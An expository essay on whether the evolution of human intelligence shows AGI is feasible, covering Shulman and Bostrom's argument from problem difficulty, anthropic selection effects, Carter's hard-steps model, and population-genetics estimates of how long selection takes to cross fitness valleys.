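# Rare accidents and complex designs among evolution's hard steps, and what each says about the difficulty of AGI

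## The argument from evolution to AI, and what a hard step is

Human intelligence took roughly four billion years to evolve, and for several decades philosophers and computer scientists have used that history as evidence about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to match people at nearly all mental tasks. Most of them conclude that since evolution produced minds without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to as well. But work in astronomy and biology suggests that a few of the transitions between the first microbes and human beings may have been so improbable that most planets like Earth never get through them. One candidate is the origin of complex cells, which make up every animal, plant and fungus. These cells most likely began when one microbe came to live inside another, and some biologists regard that merger as a freak event. If they are right,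 whether AGI is harder to build than most of these thinkers conclude depends on what the merger contributed to intelligence and whether an engineer would have to reproduce it.

Evolution by natural selection starts from mutations, which are occasional random errors in copying the genes that parents pass to their offspring. Most mutations do nothing or do harm. Sometimes one gives its carriers slightly more surviving offspring, and it then spreads over the generations until nearly every member of the population carries it.

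This spread is quick by geological standards. The physicist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, modelled a mutation with a breeding advantage *s*, so that the carriers' share grows by a factor of e^*s* in each generation. The mutation takes over a large population in about 1/*s* generations times a logarithmic factor, which is at most about 20 for humans. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage therefore takes a couple of thousand generations to spread, or well under 100,000 years in humans. The wait for the right mutation to appear can be longer, especially in a small population. If a particular mutation occurs in one birth in a billion, it will appear about once in a thousand generations in a population with a million births per generation, and the first carriers may still die out by chance.

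Natural selection favours whatever helps immediately, in an environment that keeps changing, and it has no long-term target. Carter estimated that evolution took tens of thousands of times longer to produce humans than it would have under strong, steady selection in that direction. An engineer with a target might hope to avoid much of that delay.

### The argument from problem difficulty

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight in 1976: birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it. The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument in two premises, namely that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do so then people probably can as well, before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, broke the reasoning into smaller steps. In paraphrase,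 their "argument from problem difficulty" runs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it was "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, then building a machine with human-level intelligence is not an extremely hard problem for engineers.
4. If the problem is not extremely hard for them, they will probably solve it fairly soon.
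5. Therefore engineers will, before long, produce human-level machine intelligence.

(They also discuss a second version, in which engineers rerun evolution on fast computers. It keeps the first two premises and replaces the next two with a claim about computing power.)

Shulman and Bostrom treat premise 1 as well established and are willing to grant premise 4. The dispute is over premises 2 and 3.

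According to Premise 3, what was manageable for evolution will be manageable for engineers. The argument for this premise is that natural selection can only try random variations close to what already exists, whereas people can plan and use theory. Shulman's slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for a modern civilisation. On this view, the evolutionary record sets an upper bound on difficulty, so anything blind search can find should be easier for a planner, probably much easier. But engineers have far less time and far fewer trials than evolution had, and Shulman allows that the speed-up from intelligent search may vary between problems.

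The argument also risks circularity. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in the cleverness of AI researchers needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. Someone with enough of that confidence would not need the argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely difficult for evolution. So premise 3 is useful only to someone who thinks engineers can probably match a blind process on a moderately difficult problem but isn't confident they could solve an arbitrarily hard one.

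If human intelligence was hard for evolution, premise 2 is false and the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but we still can't conclude anything about whether AGI is hard. For example, if the merger that produced complex cells was a freak event, most planets with life never acquire complex cells, and so presumably never acquire brains. Premise 2 would then be false as stated, but we still wouldn't know how hard it is to design a mind for someone who already has computers and doesn't need cells.

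### Why the fact of human evolution proves so little

Premise 2 can look like a formality. Intelligence did evolve on the one inhabited planet available for study, and it seems natural to treat that planet as typical. Shulman and Bostrom test the inference with a pair of scenarios. In the first, which they call Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to human-level brains. Human-level intelligence then develops on most planets that have life. In the second, Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path exists, so that evolution succeeds on only 1 living planet in 10^1000. (The observable universe has perhaps 10^24 stars at the outside, so success on those odds would be expected only in a universe unimaginably larger than the part astronomers can see.)

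In both scenarios, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, because the other planets have no one to ask it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in the evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

Carter explained the effect in 1983 with a mousetrap. A farmer is losing wheat from a barn and suspects either mice or rats. He sets a trap and catches a mouse. This doesn't favour the mouse theory, because the trap is too small for a rat and would have caught a mouse, if anything, under either theory. By Bayes' rule, the odds between theories A and B after seeing evidence E equal the prior odds multiplied by P(E given A) / P(E given B). If the evidence is "intelligence evolved on the observers' own planet", both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change.

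Most other facts about life on Earth do not have this problem. For example, observers can exist on a planet where nothing has evolved echolocation, the sonar of bats and dolphins. If one hypothesis puts echolocation on 1 per cent of planets that have observers and another puts it on all of them, then finding it on Earth favours the second by 100 to 1. An engineer may therefore reasonably infer from bats that sonar is not absurdly hard to evolve. The similar-looking inference from human beings to intelligence is not sound.

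How much we can conclude about premise 2 also depends on whether one's existence alone is evidence that observers are common. This question in probability is unsettled, and two principles lead to different answers.

- The self-sampling assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in some reference class, for instance all evolved intelligent beings.
- The self-indication assumption (SIA), which Shulman and Bostrom combine with SSA, tells you also to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

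They illustrate the difference with a fair coin. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. Before anyone learns a room number, heads and tails are equally likely under SSA, while tails is 100 times as likely under SIA. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the probability of heads becomes 100/101 under SSA and 1/2 under SIA.

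Applied to planets, SSA leaves the two scenarios as they were, because all evolved intelligent beings in either scenario find that evolution succeeded at home. Anyone who accepts SSA has to look for other evidence, such as the dates of the main transitions and the abilities that evolved more than once. SIA multiplies the odds in favour of Non-hard Intelligence by 10^1000, since that scenario has so many more planets with observers like us. Even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, Shulman and Bostrom note, a follower of SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the easier scenario. (SIA does not push all the way to "very easy". If intelligence usually arose early, or if aliens were everywhere, fewer observers would find themselves on an old planet under a silent sky.)

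Many people will find this too strong a conclusion to reach without looking at any fossil evidence. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports premise 2, while SSA gives a mixed picture with perhaps moderate support. People who do not accept SIA therefore still need evidence from biology to judge how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

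### Carter's hard steps

Biologists and astronomers usually take up that question by dividing the route to humans into steps. In Carter's 1983 model, life passes through intermediate steps to reach a scientific civilisation. Each step has a chance λ of happening per unit of time, so the average wait for it is 1/λ. The model can ignore steps with a short average wait, because they happen on practically every suitable planet. Carter called a step "critical" if its average wait is at least comparable to the time the planet stays habitable, which he then took to be the Sun's ten-billion-year life as an ordinary star. Most later writers say "hard step", and generally mean one that is necessary for human-like intelligence and unlikely to happen in the time available.

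The second condition makes hardness depend on the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row with an ordinary die, which is easy with hundreds of throws but counts as a hard step with only a dozen. The average wait is 42 throws, and the chance of success within a dozen is about one in four. Similarly, a transition with an average wait of 20 billion years would be hard on Earth but easy on a planet that stayed habitable for a trillion years.

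Several hard steps together make success very rare. With *n* equally hard steps, each with an average wait of 1/λ, Carter's 1983 formula for the chance of completing all of them by time *t* is (1 − e^(−λ*t*))^*n*. If there are five steps, each with an average wait ten times longer than the habitable period, about 1 planet in 130,000 would complete them all, or about 1 in 13 million if the steps can only happen in a fixed order. Odds anywhere near 1 in 10^1000 would take either a great many hard steps or a few with extremely long waits.

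Carter first argued from dates that there were only one or two hard steps, and suggested the genetic code and the "final breakthrough in cerebral development". In 2007, after climate models had shortened the Earth's habitable future, he preferred five or six. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, surveyed the candidates in the literature and found five that recur most often:

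- The origin of life, probably at least 3.7 billion years ago. That is the age of the earliest rocks with claimed chemical traces of metabolism. Comparisons of living genomes may push the last common ancestor of all present life back to between 4.2 and 4 billion years, according to Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025), a magazine article on the dispute.
- Oxygen-producing photosynthesis, in the ancestors of today's cyanobacteria, no later than about 2.4 billion years ago, when oxygen began to build up in the air. Carter's 2007 list has it at 3.5 billion years, on the strength of fossils that other researchers dispute. Human ancestors never took this step themselves, but animals depend on the oxygen.
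- Complex cells, or eukaryotes, which have a nucleus. Carter counted them as certainly present 1.8 billion years ago, with some evidence as far back as 2.5 billion. Mills and colleagues regard the date of the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes as unclear.
- Animals, about 0.6 billion years ago.
- Humans, within the last few hundred thousand years.

Other lists include sexual reproduction or the colonisation of land. These are all only candidates. Mills and colleagues, who compiled the five, argue that perhaps none of them is hard, and that each may have had to wait until the planet's surface became suitable. Complex cells, animals and humans needed increasing amounts of oxygen in the environment. The first two steps happened before the air held any oxygen, and may have had to wait for other changes, such as the formation of oceans or the cooling of the seas.

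Even a settled list of hard steps would tell an engineer little, because Carter's definition measures only how long a step takes on average. He thought eyes had a short average wait, since even a crude light detector is useful almost anywhere. He gave wings a longer one, because the rudiments of a wing are usually a burden, and freely turning wheels, which no organism is known to have evolved, a longer one still. If complex cells had a long wait, the reason might be different, perhaps that two suitable microbes seldom ended up one inside the other. Carter's formula gives the same odds for any step with a λ of one in a trillion years, whatever makes it so slow. Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence attributes empty planets to a scarcity of workable algorithms, but a sufficiently rare accident among microbes would leave the same proportion of planets empty even if such algorithms were not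 scarce.

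## Two reasons a step can be improbable: a rare event or a complex design

Carter's λ compresses everything about a step into one number, the chance per year that the step happens once the earlier ones are complete. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, works with the same quantity, which also appears in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. To discuss why λ might be low, it helps to split it in two:

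λ = *f* × *p*

Here *f* is the number of trials per year across the planet, and *p* is the chance that a trial succeeds. A trial might be the birth of an organism with a new mutation, or one microbe swallowing another without digesting it. The rate can be low because trials are few or because nearly all of them fail.

Two events can have the same average rate but be improbable for different reasons. Two old friends have lost touch and would start a business together if they met. They visit the same town on the same day about once in thirty years, and on such a day they have a one in ten chance of running into each other, so a chance meeting would take 300 years on average. A machine types random ten-digit numbers into the keypad of a locked door, one per second, and only one number opens the door. It makes about 32 million attempts a year, each with a one in ten billion chance of success,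 so opening the door would also take about 300 years on average.

The two rates alone don't distinguish these cases, but the difference would be obvious to someone trying to help. One phone call arranges the meeting, whereas opening the door requires all ten digits.

The split between *f* and *p* does not capture this difference by itself, because it depends on what counts as a trial. If every day of the friends' lives counts as a trial, *f* rises to 365 a year and *p* falls to about 1 in 110,000. So a low success rate per trial doesn't show that the thing to be found is complicated. What a success consists of matters more. The friends' meeting only requires two people who already exist to be in the same place, while the door requires ten digits that are all correct at once, and getting nine of them right doesn't open it even partway.

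### Working definitions

The rest of the discussion uses two terms for hard steps.

- A chance-event step is a hard step that is improbable because the event that sets it off is rare, although the result is simple to specify given the parts already there.
- A complex-design step is a hard step that is improbable because it needs many matched parts, and partial versions bring no advantage.

These are working definitions and not established terms in biology.

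A step counts as a complex-design step only if partial versions of the design don't help. If the keypad clicked after each correct digit, the machine would get each digit in about ten seconds and open the door in under two minutes. In evolution, a partial version that helps its carrier is the equivalent of a click. When partial versions don't help, the population faces what biologists call a fitness valley, a series of intermediate forms that are no better than the starting point, or worse.

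A finished organ with many interlocking parts is weak evidence of a complex-design step. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes how selection can build such an organ without crossing a fitness valley. Gene A is useful alone and spreads through the population. Gene B is useful only alongside A, so it spreads once A is common. Gene C spreads next because it helps carriers of both. Then a new version of A appears that works better but depends on B and C. Removing any of the three now breaks the organ, though every change was beneficial when it happened. A case for a complex-design step therefore also has to address the intermediate forms, which are usually long extinct.

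### Close relatives in the literature

Shulman and Bostrom draw a similar contrast in passing but do not develop it into a classification. They ask what luck might have played a part in the ancestry that humans share with octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Earth's geology may have been unusually favourable, or the planet may have been lucky with meteors. They consider it relatively unlikely that luck of this kind corresponds to any serious problem for AI designers. They find it somewhat less implausible that early neurons conceal "extraordinary design difficulty". Computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons impressively well, but they could still be missing something subtle.

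Yudkowsky remarks that steps hard for evolution are not necessarily hard for human engineers. His example is the wheel, which Carter also used as an example of a long wait, though evolution has produced a few freely rotating wheels at the scale of molecules, including one in ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's chemical fuel. The remark applies to both kinds of step, since an engineer might find a step easy because it depended only on a rare accident, or because planning can get around the fitness valley.

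A published classification that comes close to this one divides evolutionary innovations by the role of chance. Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, distinguish three models:

- In the Critical Path model, an innovation follows reliably once certain preconditions exist, and the preconditions need only time.
- In the Random Walk model, the innovation is very unlikely in any given period, and the odds barely change as time passes.
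- In the Many Paths model, the innovation needs many random events, but so many different combinations would serve that one of them turns up fairly soon.

Hard steps belong in Bains and Schulze-Makuch's Random Walk category, which includes innovations that need one highly improbable event and those that need several highly improbable steps in sequence. They don't separate the two cases and don't need to, because they want to know how likely complex life is on other planets, and both cases make it rare.

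*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent statement of the complex-design side. They try to explain the Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter ends in a visible spacefaring civilisation. They conjecture that the hardest transitions were those in which a code, the machinery that reads it, and the feedback that keeps the two working together all had to come together at once, and that the filter is not "a sequence of isolated improbable events". They count only two such transitions on the way to humans, the genetic code and symbolic language. Their category is narrower than the complex-design step, because a set of matched parts need not include a code.

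### Three questions to put to any step

The definitions are easier to apply to a particular transition as three questions:

1. How much has to be specified beyond the parts already present?
2. If someone brought about the triggering event by hand, would ordinary selection do the rest?
3. Would a searcher with foresight also find the step hard?

A rough unit for the amount to be specified is the yes-or-no choice. Picking one number out of ten billion takes about 33 such choices. If a thousand different numbers opened the door, about 23 choices would be enough, so the count depends on both how many outcomes are possible and how many would work. This is why the Many Paths innovations of Bains and Schulze-Makuch can be elaborate without being improbable.

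The genetic code shows how much the two ways of counting can differ. The code assigns each of 64 three-letter "words" in a gene to one of twenty amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, or to a stop signal. That allows 21^64 possible codes, or about 10^84. A great many of these would presumably have worked if all the molecules involved had used the same one, so early life did not have to hit on one particular code. Its position was like that of two people who need to settle on a shared password, any password, without being able to talk. Prokopenko and colleagues therefore treat this as a coordination problem and model it with games in which molecules do well only if they settle on matching conventions. In their account, a population can drift towards a shared code, but copying errors or molecules that exploit the others can then push it away again, so only a narrow range of histories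 ends with a shared code.

A thought experiment, and sometimes a real one, can answer the question about the triggering event. Someone introduces the two friends, or puts one microbe inside another, and then lets the process run. If small, immediately useful improvements would continue it from there within a reasonable time, the step was a chance-event step. A complex-design step usually has no single event that could trigger it, and supplying part of the result by hand achieves nothing.

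Prokopenko and colleagues argue, in effect, that the genetic code was improbable because its design is complex. Cells read their genes with ribosomes and other molecular machinery, and the genes contain the instructions for making that machinery. In their notation, a code C specifies an interpreter I = f(C), and the organism that the interpreter helps to build reproduces the code, C = g(I). The transition is complete only when a stable pair of C and I satisfies both equations. A modern ribosome would be useless in a cell without coded genes, as would coded genes in a cell without ribosomes.

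This argument has the weakness that Yudkowsky's three genes illustrate. The code and its reader depend on each other today, but that does not establish that they always did. On the widely held RNA-world hypothesis, early life used a single kind of molecule, RNA, both to store information and to speed up reactions. The first crude readers could then have been useful RNA molecules that did not need translating from any code, and mutual dependence could have come later. Prokopenko and colleagues follow earlier work in finding this hypothesis incomplete, since it does not explain how stored information came to control the chemistry. They also allow that a long period of gradual change probably preceded the threshold. The more of the system evolved in that period, the less is left to explain by a complex-design step.

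### Hard for blind search, or hard for anyone

Once a step looks like a complex-design step, the most important question is whether foresight would make it easier. Suppose the number that opens the door is the owner's telephone number. The machine still needs 300 years, because it types numbers at random and learns nothing from its failures. A person would try the telephone number within the first few minutes. But if the owner had picked the digits at random and told no one, a person would do hardly better than the machine.

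The two doors are equally hard for a blind search to open, but only the random number is intrinsically complex, meaning that it is hard for any searcher to find, even one with foresight. A design is intrinsically complex to the extent that no theory narrows the options, no one can test its parts separately, and near misses give no hint of what to change.

Freely turning wheels are hard only for blind search, at least at the size of an animal. A limb halfway to being a wheel is of little use as either, and an organ has to grow from tissue while staying connected to the rest of the body. Yudkowsky points out that human engineers can imagine a whole design and fix problems they have only imagined, so the useless halfway forms never need to exist. Engineers can also make the wheel and the axle separately and then put them together. An evolutionary step's bearing on the difficulty of AGI therefore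 depends on whether a searcher with foresight could achieve what the step achieved, even with a different design.

It is harder to find an undisputed example of intrinsic complexity in biology. Engineers' failure to make something so far doesn't establish that it is intrinsically complex, because they may only lack some piece of theory. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that human engineers had not yet built a fully self-replicating system, and that the first appearance of self-replication is a plausible hard step. Either the problem is hard for any searcher, or few engineers had seriously needed to solve it. A success is more informative, because building one working wheel shows that wheels are not intrinsically out of reach.

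Foresight can fail in some of the same ways as natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom consider an early type of nervous system that cannot be scaled up to human intelligence but spreads quickly and occupies all the available niches, so a better type never evolves. They suggest that engineers could reach similar dead ends, since they also invest in whatever works first, although people are better at abandoning a stalled approach. Intrinsic complexity is therefore a matter of degree, and any judgement about it applies only to searchers with a given body of knowledge.

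### Awkward cases

**Rare preconditions.** Some events are rare only because the conditions for them are rare. Suppose a merger between two microbes requires oxygen-rich water and happens within a few million years wherever such water exists. The merger might never happen on most planets with life, but it would not be a hard step, because λ is the rate once the earlier steps are complete. The improbable part is whatever produces the oxygen, so the three questions should be asked about that. Watson raises this possibility for complex cells, which appear in the fossil record fairly soon after oxygen built up in the air. If every transition was delayed only by its environment, as Mills and colleagues suggest, there are no hard steps to classify.

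The answer changes if the right conditions come and go. Suppose the two microbes share a pond for one season every hundred million years, and have a one in a hundred chance of merging each time. The average wait is ten billion years, longer than the Earth will stay habitable, so the merger is a hard step. If they shared the pond every year, it would take about a century. The merger is hard because the microbes get so few trials, which makes it a chance-event step. Geological luck can work the same way.

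An accident may also have to involve exactly the right partners. Suppose a planet has a million kinds of microbe, and only one combination, with one particular kind living inside another, leads to anything new. There are about 10^12 such combinations, and picking one out takes about 40 yes-or-no choices, so by this count alone the accident is harder to specify than the ten-digit code on the door.

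This is a problem for the definition of a chance-event step, and its solution depends on facts about the partners. The phone call could reunite the friends only because the caller knew whom to ring. If many pairs of microbes would work, a biologist would have to try fewer of them, and the merger is fully a chance event. If only one pair would work but there are signs of this in advance, such as one microbe having a surplus of something the other lacks, a biologist could narrow the list to a few hundred candidates and try them. The step would then be hard for blind search but fairly easy with foresight. If there are no such signs, even a biologist would face a trillion experiments, each of which might have to run for thousands of generations before it showed a benefit. The step would then be much like a complex-design step, even though it was a single merger.

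The machinery that each partner brings to the merger may be extremely intricate, but it is left out of the count because selection has already built it.

The same point makes it hard to classify designs assembled from parts that evolved for other uses. Bains and Schulze-Makuch recall the biologist François Jacob's description of evolution as a "tinkerer" that adapts existing structures to new purposes by small changes. For example, humans, octopuses and fruit flies all build their eyes with the same family of light-sensitive proteins, the opsins, and some of the same regulatory genes. Shulman and Bostrom note that these were already present in the last common ancestor of all animals with eyes. An eye was therefore a modest addition for that ancestor's descendants, but would have been a larger change for a lineage without opsins.

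Whether a step is a chance-event step or a complex-design step therefore depends on which parts were already available. A chance-event step can produce a very intricate result if nearly everything was in place and one rare rearrangement brought it together. The design work still had to happen, but it happened in earlier steps that were useful for other reasons. An engineer starts with different parts, including electric motors and computers but not opsins, so the amount left to specify has to be worked out separately for engineering.

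These cases leave no sharp line between the two definitions. Steps range from those that need a single event among parts that already fit to those that need dozens of matched changes, with no benefit until the last. Steps that need two or three matched changes fall in between, as do accidents that work only with an unusual partner.

A single transition can also contain both a rare event and a complex design. Watson considers oxygen-producing photosynthesis a good candidate for a hard step, because it arose only once and complex life depends on it. Several groups of bacteria have simpler forms of photosynthesis that release no oxygen. The oxygen-producing form couples two light-harvesting systems, photosystems I and II, and adds a unique catalyst that splits water. If the two photosystems evolved in separate bacteria and a rare transfer of genes brought them into one cell, that part of the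 transition was a chance event. If a molecule that can almost split water is no use to a cell, and several changes had to come together before the catalyst worked, then the catalyst was a complex design. Engineers can split water by other means, though, such as an electric current. The origin of complex cells might also divide into two parts, a merger and the long mutual adjustment that followed. For transitions like these, the three questions have to be asked of each component separately, and the answers may differ.

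## How long natural selection needs to find a design

Population genetics has a formula for how long natural selection takes to find a single mutation that is useful as soon as it appears. A design that needs several changes takes longer, and how much longer depends mostly on whether each change helps its carriers straight away.

### One useful mutation

Suppose a population has *N* births in each generation, and each newborn has a chance μ of carrying a particular useful mutation. About *N*μ new carriers then appear per generation, but most of their family lines soon die out through bad luck. Suppose also that carriers have 1 + *s* surviving offspring on average, with the number varying at random from parent to parent, and let *p* be the chance that a new carrier's line survives for good. The line dies out only if every offspring's line dies out, so

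1 − *p* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*p*)

When the advantage *s* is small, the solution is *p* ≈ 2*s*. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage therefore disappears 98 times out of 100. Multiplying the number of trials by the chance of success gives

average wait ≈ 1 / (*N* × μ × 2*s*) generations

The one-in-a-billion mutation from the earlier example appears about once in 1,000 generations in a population with a million births per generation. With a 1 per cent advantage it succeeds once in 50 appearances, so the average wait is 50,000 generations. It then takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, or 2,800, to spread through the population. Yudkowsky uses the same formula to get 875 generations for a 3 per cent advantage in a population of half a million. In a population of a billion microbes, the average wait for the same mutation is only 50 generations, which is less than the time it takes to spread.

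Many different changes to a gene may be useful, which shortens the wait. Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, estimated how often useful mutations arise in a population with a million human births a year. Each newborn has about five new mutations in genes or in the DNA that regulates them, so each gene gets roughly 250 new mutations a year across the population. They guessed that one in 10,000 of these is an improvement, so each gene gets a useful mutation about every 40 years. About 98 per cent of mutations with a 1 per cent advantage die out, so the wait for a successful one is about 2,000 years.

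### What rewarded intermediates do

Wilf and Ewens, a mathematician and a population geneticist, were answering the objection that evolution has not had enough time to produce complicated organisms. They compare two ways of guessing a secret word of *L* letters from an alphabet of *K* letters. In the first, the player guesses the whole word at once and hears only whether it is right. This takes *K*^*L* rounds on average. In the second, the player learns after each round which letters are right, keeps them, and guesses again only at the others. The average number of rounds is then approximately

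(ln *L* + 0.577) / ln(*K*/(*K* − 1)) + 0.5

For a word of 20 letters from a four-letter alphabet, such as a short stretch of DNA, the first method takes 4^20 rounds, or about 1.1 trillion, and the second takes about 13. With the second method, on average a quarter of the wrong letters become correct in each round, so about 15 are still wrong after the first round and 11 after the second.

In evolution, keeping a correct letter corresponds to a useful mutation spreading through the population. Wilf and Ewens apply the formula to a genome of 20,000 genes in which one variant in 40 is an improvement. Guessing every gene at once would take 40^20,000 rounds, a number with about 32,000 digits. Keeping each improvement cuts that to about 400 rounds, or roughly 400 years in their example. If only one useful mutation in 50 survives, the time rises to about 21,000 years, plus the time the last mutations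 need to spread.

In cases between the two methods, some partial words earn a reward. The table gives the average number of rounds needed to find the 20-letter word when the player can keep only complete blocks of a given size.

| What the player can keep | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|
| Each correct letter | 13 |
| Each correct block of four letters | about 580 |
| Each correct block of ten letters | about 1.6 million |
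| Only the complete word | about 1.1 trillion |

The search time depends much more on the size of the largest block that has to be right all at once than on the length of the word. A 200-letter word with a reward for each correct letter takes about 21 rounds, far fewer than a ten-letter word with no partial rewards.

The calculation assumes that each letter is useful whatever the other letters are, so all of them can improve in parallel. But mutations like Yudkowsky's genes A, B and C, each useful only once the previous one is common, have to spread one after another. In the population with a million births per generation, 20 such mutations would take about 20 times 53,000 generations, or just over a million. For microbes that divide once a day, that is only about 3,000 years, so even a long sequence of mutations can spread quickly if each one is useful when it arises.

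### Crossing a fitness valley

The time needed changes when a design requires two mutations and the first is harmful by itself. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* describes the simplest fitness valley as three successive genotypes, 0, 1 and 2. Genotype 2 is fitter than genotype 0, but a lineage has to pass through genotype 1 to reach it, and genotype 1 is less fit than either. If genotype 1 is exactly as fit as genotype 0, the valley is a plateau.

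In a large population, a harmful mutation has practically no chance of taking over by luck, but the second mutation can arise without that. Mutation keeps producing new carriers of the first, and one of them may acquire the second before its line dies out. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling. *Stochastic Tunneling of Two Mutations in a Population of Cancer Cells* (Haeno, Maruvka and colleagues, 2013) models it in a population of cells that can become cancerous, where cells with two particular alterations may arise even though those with only the first never took over.

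Iwasa, Michor and Nowak worked out the rate in *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics* (2004), and Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, extended the theory to longer valleys and a wide range of population sizes. If type 1 has a disadvantage δ, a new line of type 1 produces about 1/δ carriers in total before it dies out. Each carrier has a chance μ₂ of producing the second mutation, and the resulting double mutant has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading. The number of successful crossings per generation is therefore about

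*N* × μ₁ × (μ₂/δ) × 2*s*

Suppose a population has a hundred million microbes and each mutation occurs at a rate of one in a billion per generation. Microbes with only the first mutation (type 1) have a disadvantage of 1 per cent, and those with both (type 2) have an advantage of 1 per cent. At any moment about ten microbes carry only the first mutation. A double mutant appears about once in a hundred million generations and has a 1 in 50 chance of spreading, so the average wait is 5 billion generations, or nearly 14 million years at one generation a day. The same population would wait an average of only 500 generations for a single mutation that gave the same advantage by itself.

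A plateau is much easier to cross, because neutral lines sometimes last a long time and become large. The rate is roughly *N* × μ₁ × √(2*s* × μ₂), which gives a wait of about 2 million generations in this example, or some 6,000 years. But a very slight disadvantage turns a plateau into a valley. With these numbers, the neutral formula holds only if type 1 lowers its carriers' fitness by less than about five parts in a million.

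Very small populations can also cross by the direct route, since chance can make a slightly harmful mutation universal among a few dozen individuals. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* gives a formula for the population size above which tunnelling becomes the main route, which is about 800 with the numbers used above. A single population of 100 would take 3 or 4 billion generations to cross, slightly less than the 5 billion for the population of a hundred million. The way a species is divided up can matter as much as its size. If the hundred million microbes lived in a million separate groups of 100, one group would cross after about a million generations.

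Real populations cross fitness valleys. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* lists cancers, microbes and the variants behind pandemic waves as cases where a second mutation made up for the harm done by the first.

Each further harmful intermediate multiplies the wait by δ/μ, which is ten million in this example. So the number of matched changes a population can manage is small, and it depends heavily on population size. Suppose that all of the roughly 10^30 microbes on Earth formed a single population and divided once a day, which is far too generous. The formula would allow them a design with four harmful intermediates in about a million years, while one with five would take some 14 trillion years. In a population of a million animals that breed once a year, a single harmful intermediate already means a wait of 500 billion years. The same design could then be a hard step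 for animals and routine for bacteria. (These formulas are for organisms that reproduce without sex. Sex can bring two mutations together from different parents, and it can also separate them again.)

The wait also depends on how exact the result has to be. Proteins switch genes on or off by attaching to short DNA "words". *Waiting for regulatory sequences to appear* (2007) estimates how long a particular word takes to turn up somewhere in a 1,000-letter stretch of DNA in a human-sized population. The average is about 100,000 years for six letters. For eight letters it is 650 million years, or 375 million if the stretch already contains a version with seven letters right. But proteins will often attach to a word that is slightly wrong, and if seven correct letters out of eight are enough, the wait falls to about 60,000 years.

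### When the search takes exponentially long

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. In a polynomial problem, doubling the input's length multiplies the work by a fixed factor, such as four or eight. In an exponential problem, such as guessing a whole word at once, each extra letter multiplies the work, so even the fastest computer can't handle long inputs.

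Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, asked what kind of problem evolution faces when it must find a gene with a new function. In their basic model, a sequence works if it differs from an ideal sequence in no more than a certain share of its letters. All other sequences are equally useless, so selection favors none of them over the others and the population drifts among them at random.

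They proved that the outcome depends on whether a sequence can still work with more than three-quarters of its letters wrong. A random sequence differs from the target sequence in about three-quarters of its places, since there are four possible letters. Closer to the target, drift tends to lead away from it. If half the letters are right, half of all mutations spoil a correct letter. The other half hit a wrong letter, but only a third of those correct it. Three mutations therefore lead away from the target for every one that leads towards it.

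A typical bacterial gene has about 1,000 letters. *Detailed proofs for "The time scale of evolutionary innovation"*, the supplement to the paper, gives an average search time of about 10^65 generations if a working version may have half of them wrong. Fast-dividing bacteria have had at most about 10^14 generations since life began. If 10^24 separate populations searched for all that time, starting far from the target, the chance that any of them would succeed is less than one in 10^26. Scattering many targets at random over the space of sequences helps little, because by the supplement's formula the bound on the search time stays too high until there are about 10^40 targets.

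Chatterjee and colleagues then describe a solution, which they call regeneration. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by mistake, and the spare copy is free to change. If a copy of a gene *L* letters long starts only *k* letters away from something useful, it has a chance of at least (1/(4*L*))^*k* of reaching it directly. For a 1,000-letter gene two letters short of a new function, that is at least one in 16 million per copy. Nearly all copies drift away and never reach the new function, but if duplication keeps supplying new ones, one will soon succeed. On this account, evolution can find a new design quickly if it has already found a similar one.

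In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), the evolutionary biologist Claus Wilke accepts the mathematics but says that the conclusion follows from the assumption of wide, flat valleys. Anyone can construct a model in which the search takes exponential time, or one in which it takes logarithmic time, as Wilf and Ewens did. He argues that the regeneration process amounts to saying that evolution succeeds where useful sequences lie close to existing ones. He thinks the open problem is how close together they actually are, which has to be determined by experiment. As evidence that they are often close, he cites an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from noncoding DNA since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

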